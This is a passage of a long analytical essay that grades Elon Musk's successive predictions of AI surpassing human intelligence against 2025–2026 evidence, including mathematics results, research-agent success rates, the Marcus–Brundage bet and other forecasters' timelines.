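GPT-5's total score was more than double its predecessor's, but it scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A new employee who learns on Monday how the office files invoices will usually remember on Friday. GPT-5 could use such an instruction while it remained in the conversation, but the model itself did not retain it.

Other researchers soon objected to the scoring. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questioned the equal weights and asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticized the plain average because it lets strong abilities offset missing ones. Taking the tenth root of the product of the ten scores instead would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to 0.

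That seems too harsh. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Nobody concluded that he had no intelligence. But he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, and Reynolds is right that keeping notes in an external file or a very long conversation imitates memory without fully replacing it. The difference is serious for a month-long project but hardly matters for a hard question that takes ten minutes.

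Matching a well-educated adult is a much easier standard than Musk's, which was to surpass the smartest human alive, and GPT-5 still fell 43 points short of it. The test does put AI at a disadvantage in one way, because a system gets full marks in mathematics for matching an educated adult and nothing extra for matching a gifted mathematician. Its greatest strengths therefore can't offset its weaknesses.

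Neither test covers models released in the last weeks of 2025, such as Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These were better than the models tested, but a few weeks of progress would not have closed gaps this large.

### The case that he was nearly right

The outstanding result of 2025 was in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six perfectly and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for a general-purpose reasoning model. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes both companies. When Musk spoke to Tangen in April 2024, the best public model was roughly as good as GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 10 in the table above for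 mathematics at an ordinary adult's level.

The best defense of Musk takes the softer reading of his prediction. If a Nobel-winning chemist and the best chatbot had taken the same hundred-question exam in December 2025, with questions drawn evenly from every university department, the chatbot would almost certainly have scored higher. It would also have finished in minutes and written better Portuguese. On this view, the Remote Labor Index mostly shows that AI was bad at making videos and floor plans, and the zero for memory reflects a limitation that Molaison shared. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* quotes Yigit Ihlamur, an AI investor and researcher, making a version of this argument at the time of the prediction. "Elon is right," Ihlamur said, adding that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas."

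The defense has some force, but it fails because exam questions from every department reward breadth of knowledge, where computers have the greatest advantage. When people call someone the smartest person alive, they usually mean something closer to skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems than knowing the most facts. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on reasoning tasks set at the level of an educated adult. A system that still fell short of ordinary adults in reasoning, and further short in working memory and vision, was not smarter overall than the smartest human. Humans clearly won even at the Olympiad, where five teenagers scored all 42 points.

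On the strict reading, the forecast missed by a wide margin. Ihlamur concedes that it failed with the words "not all areas", and any one of the hundreds of freelance projects that the agents failed would be enough to show it. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction "missed", which is correct on both readings, though the size of the miss is debatable on the softer one.

"Nearly right" can also mean close in time. The gluon formula came in February 2026, less than two months after the deadline, and the attack on HAWK followed five months later. In early 2024 many experts still expected human-level AI to take decades. A forecast of 2060 may prove further off than Musk's, and critics who thought his date absurd should credit him with seeing how fast the field was moving. But he had said that AI would probably be smarter than any human within 21 months, and people who planned around that date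 were misled.

The prediction also missed its outer date, April 8, 2026. Jensen Huang had announced the arrival of AGI a few weeks earlier, but by a definition that has little to do with the smartest human. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet. Marcus is a party to that bet, so his count should be treated with some caution. Musk's own words are better evidence. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, so he evidently did not think AI could already do all the intellectual work people do on computers. On the softer reading, the April miss is less clear than the December one because the models had improved in between, but Musk has not pointed to any system that fulfilled the prediction.

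## Smarter than any human by the end of 2026

Musk was already naming 2026 in June 2025, when his forecast for 2025 still had six months to run. He was speaking in San Francisco at AI Startup School, which the startup investor Y Combinator advertised in *Join us at AI Startup School* as a free conference for 2,000 computer science students and recent graduates. According to a Chinese transcript of the talk, he told the audience that digital superintelligence was very close, and that if it didn't come that year it would certainly come the next.

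If he meant the same by "digital superintelligence" as he had in 2023, the talk moved his latest date for AI smarter than any single human to December 31, 2026. That date had been April 2026 in the interview with Tangen and October 2026 in Riyadh. Musk went from "probably" to certainty as the date moved back, although forecasters who repeatedly extend their deadlines usually become less sure.

In the same talk, Musk told the students that he preferred the word "engineer" to "researcher" because, apart from occasional breakthroughs in basic algorithms, the work was all engineering. Engineers can schedule the construction of a data center, and if more computing reliably produces more intelligence, they can roughly schedule gains in intelligence too, but they cannot schedule a breakthrough. His date therefore depended on AI needing few new ideas, an assumption that critics such as Marcus doubt.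 GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories, for example, may well need a new idea to fix.

By September Musk was less definite. He said only that AI could be more intelligent than any individual human by 2026, speaking on the All-In podcast, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). In October he switched to defining AGI by the computer-work threshold. He later predicted AGI for 2026 without defining it, so he may have meant either threshold.

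In December, Musk told xAI's staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters that xAI could become the market leader if it survived the next two to three years, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. Business Insider obtained an account of the meeting. Musk said $20 billion to $30 billion was coming in each year, and suggested that xAI could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026.

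This forecast is narrower than the others because it concerns one company. It is some evidence that Musk believes his dates, since he gave employees much the same date he gave the public. But a chief executive has reasons to encourage employees too, particularly at a company trailing its rivals.

Gizmodo was harsher, arguing that Musk's position on AGI depends on what will promote his companies at the time. Its main example was from 2023, when he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development while setting up his own AI project. The episode is a good reason to distrust his stated motives but a weaker one to distrust his predicted date, because someone who sincerely expected AGI within a few years might also want rivals to pause while he caught up.

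### Ten times better every year

Musk gave his fullest argument for 2026 on the podcast Moonshots, in an interview with hosts Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin at Tesla's factory in Texas. The episode came out on January 6, 2026, but they must have recorded it in 2025, because Musk said, "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026." He added that he had been saying so "for a while". He had been predicting 2026 for the previous six months, but in May 2024 he had said "next year", meaning 2025, which neither host brought up.

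According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk thought better algorithms alone could increase what he called intelligence density by a factor of 100 on the same computer. He used the term to mean how much intelligence a model of a given file size can hold. Computers were also improving, and companies were spending more on them, so he expected AI to improve about tenfold a year for the foreseeable future.

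Fortune reported that he had made a similar claim in Riyadh in October 2024, when he said AI would get ten times better that year. Three such years, from 2024 through 2026, would make AI a thousand times better. But "better" has no unit here. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the scores of OpenAI's models only about doubled between 2023 and 2025, though computing power or efficiency might still have grown a hundredfold over the same period.

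Musk did not say how much each tenfold increase improves AI's abilities or how much further AI has to improve. Without both numbers, tenfold growth does not imply a date. The growth he described is a good reason to expect rapid progress, which did follow, but it is compatible with AI passing the smartest human in 2026, 2028 or 2035.

He also cited his own position in the industry, saying that he was "on the court", not just sitting courtside, and that developments in AI still astonished him several times a week. People who run AI companies do see new models before the public does, so their impressions deserve some weight. But Musk had the same early access when he predicted 2025.

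Musk gave a more concrete idea of what he expected when he said that AI could not yet do rocket engineering, but "probably will be able to next year". Blundin, whose startup incubator has a company working on mechanical design, said that AI could design brackets and parts but not quite rockets. Musk then said that in a year AI could probably be "meaningfully helpful". This is a much weaker claim, since a tool can help a rocket engineer without being able to do the job, and a critic and a defender could each quote him accurately from the same exchange.

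### From Davos to the witness stand

On January 22, 2026, Musk appeared at Davos with Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock and is interim co-chair of the World Economic Forum. When Fink asked him to look ten or 20 years ahead, Musk said he didn't know what would happen in ten years, but that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and "no later than next year" (2027). According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he did not define "smarter than any human" or say "at anything".

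The second half of that answer is the firmer commitment, because "no later than" leaves almost no room for a miss, while "might" could fairly describe a one-in-three chance. In seven months, Musk had moved his outside deadline from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, although headlines focused on the earlier year.

Fink also asked about bottlenecks, and Musk named electricity. He said chip production was growing exponentially while the power supply in most countries barely grew, so "maybe even later this year" companies would make more chips than they could turn on. China was the exception, he said, because it was building so much solar power. Musk called power the limit on AI's "deployment", and a shortage would limit how many copies of an AI could run. That matters for his prediction that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by 2030 or 2031. It would be a weak explanation for failing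 to build an AI smarter than any one human, since a single working system would be enough.

He closed the session by telling the audience that, for quality of life, it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. He had told the Moonshots hosts the same. A forecaster who follows this advice will give dates that are too early, although Musk didn't say that he applies it to his forecasts.

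In March, Musk gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. When someone suggested that full AGI would arrive by the end of the year, he answered, "Feels like it." He also responded to a video claiming that humanity had three years left, saying that about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026).

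Gizchina considered the three-year figure consistent with Musk's forecast of AGI around 2026. The two conflict if both refer to AI surpassing any single human, because three years from March 2026 is March 2029. The figure fits much better if he was thinking of AI surpassing humanity as a whole, which a video about humanity's remaining time could easily have suggested, but he didn't say which he meant. Because they were short replies to other people's posts, these two remarks probably shouldn't count for much in either direction.

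On April 28, Musk testified under oath in Oakland, California, as the first witness in his suit against OpenAI. Questioned by his own lawyer, he described AGI as the point at which AI becomes as smart as any human or smarter. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him telling the jury, "My guess is AI will probably be smarter than any human... next year." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he expects it "as soon as next year", which would make 2027 the earliest date instead of the likeliest, but the direct quotation is a better guide to his prediction.

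The oath itself adds little, since a court can hardly prove that a guess about the future was insincere. What makes the testimony informative is that Musk had a reason to name an early date. He was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission to develop AI safely, and the closer such powerful AI was, the more that accusation mattered. Yet he gave a later year than he had on Moonshots. By the end of April, then, he apparently no longer thought that 2026 was the most likely year. (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported the following month that he had lost the case.)

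### Mathematics and forecasting

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the best evidence for Musk's prediction comes from mathematics. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in the subject. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many of the best mathematicians since then had tried to prove it.

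A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

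That is an extraordinary result, even though the model made no reported progress on the other 91 percent. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians, wrote about 1,500 papers over six decades. The single prompts also matter, because a person who only states the problem can't have steered the model to the answer. The work is easier to trust than most new mathematics because about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of checking.

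No living mathematician could match that breadth. If "smarter than any human" referred only to mathematics, Musk could reasonably say his prediction had come true.

But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward each success without human graders. Most tasks that require intelligence don't provide such quick and certain feedback. A manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and may never learn how the other candidate would have done.

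Forecasting world events is closer to that kind of judgment, and AI has caught up there too. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Luck may have played a part in a single season's result, but Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) offers a steadier comparison. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could be due to chance, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

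The speed of that change supports Musk's general view of AI, but the result is a tie. The best bots forecast about as well as a team of skilled people, which is remarkable but still slightly short of being smarter than any human at forecasting.

### Research tasks and robots

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the prediction comes from OpenAI's own records. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs (watching over a model while it learns), but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

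These tasks are an afternoon's work for somebody at OpenAI. They involve computers, documentation and code, where AI ought to be strongest, and the agents still failed at more than half. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. The success rate across all their work is lower if they mostly chose tasks they thought an agent could manage, but it could be higher if they kept the easy jobs that would take longer to explain than to do.

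A 46 percent success rate on single tasks means a much lower rate on projects in which each task must succeed before the next can start. If a two-day project consists of four such tasks, their chances of success are independent, and nobody steps in, an agent finishes it 0.46⁴ of the time, or about 4.5 percent. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, so this calculation is too pessimistic. But it shows why a system can solve a major mathematical problem and still need supervision on a week of routine work.

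The earlier score of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, the test of whole freelance projects, is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in December 2026, because it dates from October 2025 and the agents tested were several generations behind today's. OpenAI's figures are more recent, but they come from a single employer, so they don't show how well AI would do on architectural drawings or a video edit. They do show that AI was still unreliable in one of its best fields a year later.

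Robots lag further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and tested them on ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Systems built for robots can do much better on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

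How much this counts against Musk depends on the forecast. In Riyadh he had promised AI that could do anything a human can do, and a system that fails 39 times in 100 as a simulated humanoid clearly can't. His forecasts for 2026 are more modest. On Moonshots he predicted that Tesla's robots would surpass the best surgeons in about three years, and at Davos he expected the company to start selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027. He evidently didn't expect AI to master physical work by the end of 2026, and we don't judge people's intelligence by their physical skill, so it would be unfair to count the robot failures against those forecasts.

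### Why the same words give opposite verdicts

"Smarter than any human" could mean that the best AI outperforms the best person at some hard intellectual tasks, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 are enough to meet that standard. On a stricter reading, the best AI must at least match the best person at every intellectual task, and the coding tasks that OpenAI's agents failed are enough to refute the claim.

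These verdicts would keep differing for a long time as AI improves. Suppose the list has a hundred tasks and AI surpasses people on 5, then 50, then 95. Throughout, it would be the best at some hard things but not at least as good as people at everything. Two people could agree about every result and still disagree for years about whether Musk was right.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but hardly anyone concluded that it was smarter than him. So being the best at one hard task can't be enough to make an AI smarter than any human, or Musk would have been predicting something that happened decades ago.

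Musk's wording in 2023 and 2024 invited the strict reading, and the IBM definition of AGI that Gizmodo quotes is just as demanding, requiring AI to "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". On this reading, the prediction will fail by a wide margin. OpenAI's agents would have to go from completing 46 percent of an afternoon's tasks to completing practically all of them by the end of 2026.

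The softer reading, about overall ability, fits the Davos wording better but is much harder to judge. In December 2025, the objection to it was that AI was ahead because it knew many facts, while people still reasoned better about unfamiliar problems. That objection is now much weaker, because AI has proved conjectures that had no existing proof to look up.

A defender of Musk's prediction still has to say which AI is smarter than any human. His words most naturally describe a single system, but people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote the October manuscripts, various developers' bots did the forecasting, and GPT-6.2 Astra controlled the humanoid. Combining the achievements of several systems would also justify combining those of several people, and the comparison would then no longer be with any one human. One general-purpose model may now be able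 to do most of these things nearly as well as the specialist, but showing this would require testing one model on all of them.

Because of the research tasks, the evidence is slightly against Musk's prediction. A person who was smarter than everyone else alive and had trained in AI research would finish well over half of the jobs that take OpenAI's staff an afternoon. A laboratory would be wise to choose the AI over any mathematician to prove a conjecture, but it would still choose a person to run a six-month project and notice when the plan had stopped making sense. A laboratory may already have a stronger system, and Musk's "we might have AI" would cover one that the public can't use. But the 46 percent figure comes from inside a leading laboratory, which makes it less likely that such a system exists.

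If AI falls short at the end of December, Musk's Brier score will depend on which of his statements is scored. In June 2025 he was certain. If that means 99 percent, he would score 0.99², or 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. "I think we'll hit AGI", at perhaps 70 percent, would score 0.49, though he could argue that he meant the computer-work threshold judged against an ordinary office worker, which AI is closer to meeting. His "might" at Davos, at perhaps 35 percent, would score 0.12. His prediction of "no later than next year" doesn't expire until December 31, 2027.

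## Superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027

On August 31, 2026, Musk again named the end of 2027, but was more specific about what AI would do. Replying on X to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" by then. He made an exception for work that requires "shaping atoms". The post, which Marcus reproduces, contains no "probably" or "might".

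About three weeks later, Musk made a similar prediction in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. In May 2021, Chollet had forecast that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Around September 22, 2026, he said this forecast looked more obvious by the day. Musk called Chollet's timeline "conservative" and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest" (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

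### What the two predictions require

The August prediction goes further than Musk's October 2025 definition of AGI, the computer-work threshold. An AI that did every office job as well as a competent employee would arguably meet that definition, but it would not be superhuman. A superhuman chess program beats the world champion, so the natural test of the prediction is whether AI does better than the best person at each digital task.

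That test needs adjusting for some tasks. A tax return can't be better than correct, so AI could be superhuman at filling in returns only by working faster or by making fewer mistakes over thousands of them. Screenplays have no such limit on quality, so readers who didn't know who wrote what would have to prefer the AI's work to that of the best screenwriters.

Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) gives a milder version of the prediction, in which AI will "match or exceed" human capability in "nearly every category" of digital work. Musk wrote neither "match" nor "nearly". The article also lists professions, including law and accounting, but the list comes from a summary circulating on X. Musk's post is therefore a better basis for judging the prediction in 2028.

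The success rate of OpenAI's research agents rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Their odds of success therefore grew by a factor of 2.9 in seven months, from about 0.30 to about 0.85. If the odds keep growing at that pace for another 14 months, they will reach about 6.9 in December 2027, a success rate of 87 percent. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's staff may give the agents harder tasks as they improve. But even at this pace, the agents would still fail at about one in eight of an afternoon's tasks, so Musk's prediction requires faster progress.

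The scope of the September prediction depends on what Musk meant by "fields". *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists Chollet's examples as physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and archaeology, so Musk was probably thinking of the sciences. He didn't repeat his exception for physical work, and scientists do a lot of it, such as running chemical reactions and digging at archaeological sites.

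If Musk meant only the science that people do at a computer, his August prediction already covered it, and three weeks later he had pushed the deadline back a year. If he meant all of science, AI would also have to run experiments and excavations better than people. And if he meant every field of human work, it would have to outdo surgeons and plumbers, which requires far better robots. Jin reports that Musk has predicted at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years. When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's robot forecasts, Brooks called them a "hallucination" and said no deployed humanoid was close to even 1 percent as productive as a person.

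Musk also changed the subject slightly when he called Chollet's timeline too conservative, a criticism that makes sense only if both men were predicting the same event. Chollet had predicted that scientists would come to depend on computing, which could happen without AI outperforming any of them.

### "Super intelligence has arrived"

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Two days later Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," and welcomed his readers to the Singularity (the hypothetical point when AI starts to advance too fast for people to follow). Investment Watch Blog (2026) reproduces the post.

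Musk has since said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet his definition of superintelligence, because it would show that AI had done something beyond current human ability. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, which reported the remarks in December, treats the hypothesis as unresolved. But according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library had verified a proof by November 25.

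In 2023 Musk had defined digital superintelligence as AI "smarter than any human, at anything". If he still meant that in November, he was announcing that his August prediction had come true 13 months early, which one theorem can't establish. The newer definition is much weaker, and a computer arguably met it in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this for more than a century, and the proof involved more cases than anyone could check by hand. Nobody called that computer superintelligent, because Appel and Haken had specified exactly what it should check.

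Claude did far more of the thinking than that computer did. But the November post is best read as a change of definition, and the deadline for the prediction about "anything digital" is still more than a year away.

### Marcus's reply

On September 2, Marcus responded to the August post by comparing it with Musk's April 2024 forecast. "Essentially, all he did was quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027," Marcus wrote. He had offered to bet $1 million, as he had in 2024, and Musk again did not respond. Marcus expected more such predictions as long as they raised Musk's share prices and journalists did not challenge them.

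Marcus is right that Musk didn't acknowledge the earlier date, but Musk may have changed more than the date. If the 2024 forecast is read strictly, as Marcus has always read it, the August prediction is nearly the same claim. On the softer reading, AI could fulfill the 2024 forecast and still lose to specialists, and Musk has now ruled out such losses for anything done on a computer. In that case he set a later date for a harder task, which is a different fault from repeating a failed prediction with a new date.

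Musk had already named 2027 before August, as the latest date at Davos in January and as his best guess in court in April. He kept to that year for most of 2026, until he said "maybe 2028" in September.

Mehta describes the same record in the opposite way, writing that Musk had "once again brought forward" his timeline. In 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040. The 2027 date is earlier than that, but two years later than the date he gave in April 2024.

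### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus's main evidence that Musk would be wrong again was the bet with Miles Brundage, in which AI had so far met "approximately zero" of the ten challenges. The two men agreed on the bet on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage chose these tasks:

1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions;
2. read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
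3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, with no made-up facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert;
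7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries;
10. convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with "little or no human involvement". The list includes four of the five tests from Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they excluded physical tasks.

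Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, so he was either very confident or not thinking much about the money. Each man has promised to donate his sum whatever happens, so the bet decides only who picks the charity. In an early 2025 snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

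The bet is a convenient check on Musk's prediction because all ten tasks are digital and the deadline is the same. If Musk is right, AI should succeed at all ten, and one clear failure would refute him. Brundage can win even if AI fails at two, but three of the tasks require prize-caliber work, so AI must do at least one of those for him to win.

"Approximately zero" looks too low for the mathematical task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task's structure, Marcus and Brundage clarified that a system succeeds if it formalizes 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, provided the proofs rest on results that are already in formal libraries or only a few pages away from them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. AI that can formalize new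 mathematics on that scale could almost certainly handle 20 ordinary papers, although the judges would still want a demonstration.

Alpöge's proof came 11 weeks after Marcus wrote, but there were earlier signs of AI's mathematical ability. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August, Litt had conceded a separate bet, accepting that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

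Whether AI has met the coding task is more a matter of interpretation. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. That is more than 50 times the length the bet requires. But a working program is a far more exact specification than a plain-language description, and a non-expert could not have supervised the work in the same way. "Bug-free" is also a strict standard, since few human programmers write 10,000 lines without an error.

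The main obstacle to the legal briefs and obituaries is that AI still makes things up, which Marcus put first among its remaining faults. But the bet's budget for each task should be enough to build a system that checks every case and date before submitting the work. The film and novel tasks are probably achievable too. The video game is harder to predict because the player has to learn from experience, and learning that lasts was GPT-5's main weakness.

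Nobody has yet pointed to an AI-written book or screenplay that deserves a Pulitzer or an Oscar. The case for a Nobel-caliber discovery is better, but the Riemann proof doesn't meet the condition about human involvement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that AI could have done it alone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is much more positive about November's results, but agrees that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

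OpenAI's October manuscripts come closer to meeting that condition, since most of them began with a single prompt. Their supporters would have to show that some of the results are paradigm-shifting, which is difficult in mathematics because a proof often confirms what experts already believed, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

By a fair count for December 2026, AI could almost certainly do one of the tasks and could probably do five more with the effort the bet allows. One is unclear, and three are not done. Brundage would lose on that count, with seven at most. Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible only as a count of tasks that somebody has demonstrated to the bet's standard. It is also at the bottom of the range that Marcus had considered likely as early as the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the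 tasks by then, and that it would not be a shock if none were solved.

### Will success in mathematics spread?

Whether AI does the remaining tasks by the end of 2027 depends largely on how well the methods that worked in mathematics apply to other fields, and Marcus thinks they won't apply very widely. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. Business and biology have nothing comparable, and a computer can't verify a business decision the way it can verify a proof. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that the proof won't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

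Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes AI research, so success there could produce better AI, which might then do well at work that is hard to test.

Despite their tone, the two agree that AI improves fastest where it can check its results. They disagree about how much work that covers, and whether better AI research will make up for slower progress on the rest. Tax returns are a poor example for Marcus's side, since an expert can check one against the rules, though slowly and at some cost. Negotiation is a better example because, like hiring, it provides poor feedback.

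Marcus has the stronger case if Musk's prediction is taken literally. "Anything digital" includes negotiating by email, choosing whom to hire and writing a comedy that people find funny, and the prediction fails if AI is still worse than the best people at any one of these. Yudkowsky's argument is more relevant to how much digital work people will still do better than AI, which could be very little.

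### Who else expects it by 2027

Other AI executives have started to say similar things. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen," according to a post that Marcus reproduces. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the warning in its title to Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief. Neither remark is a dated forecast, and both men, like Musk, run businesses that depend on AI.

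More useful comparisons come from people who gave dates or probabilities. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) on November 10. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates in a debate that Patel published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

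| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, August | Superhuman at anything digital | By the end of 2027 |
| Musk, September | Beats "all fields" | By the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |
| AI Futures Project | Can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
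| Patel | Matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
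| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

The AI Futures Project's forecast is the closest to Musk's August prediction, with almost the same milestone and the same deadline. This is a large change for its forecasters. Before this update, even the one who expected AI to replace the best AI researchers soonest had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is the mechanism Yudkowsky worries about.

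They still give Musk's milestone only about an even chance, and "virtually all tasks" is a lower bar than "anything" because it allows a few exceptions. If 50 percent is right and we read Musk's flat "will be able to" as 95 percent, his expected Brier score is about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for someone who says 50 percent. By this measure, he is overconfident, though his date may be reasonable as one possibility.

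Patel had previously estimated that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but revised that estimate largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel's forecast for all fields is two years later than the latest date Musk gave Chollet, and it requires AI only to match the best experts.

Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, which goes well beyond being able to do digital work, so the 13 years between it and Musk's 2027 don't measure how much they disagree. Erdil's 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is a better comparison because its deadline, "before 2029", is the same as Musk's "2028, at the latest". Erdil's total probability for superhuman digital work by then could be somewhat higher if AI might also reach that level more gradually.

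The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with Musk's. Its milestone is easier than his in one important way, because AI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional in each occupation, not the best person alive. It also leaves out mainly physical jobs, as he did in August. Yet its median dates are about 20 years later than his, and they assume the event happens this century. The word "every" accounts for some of the gap, since AI falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the date, but Musk's "anything" is just as strict.

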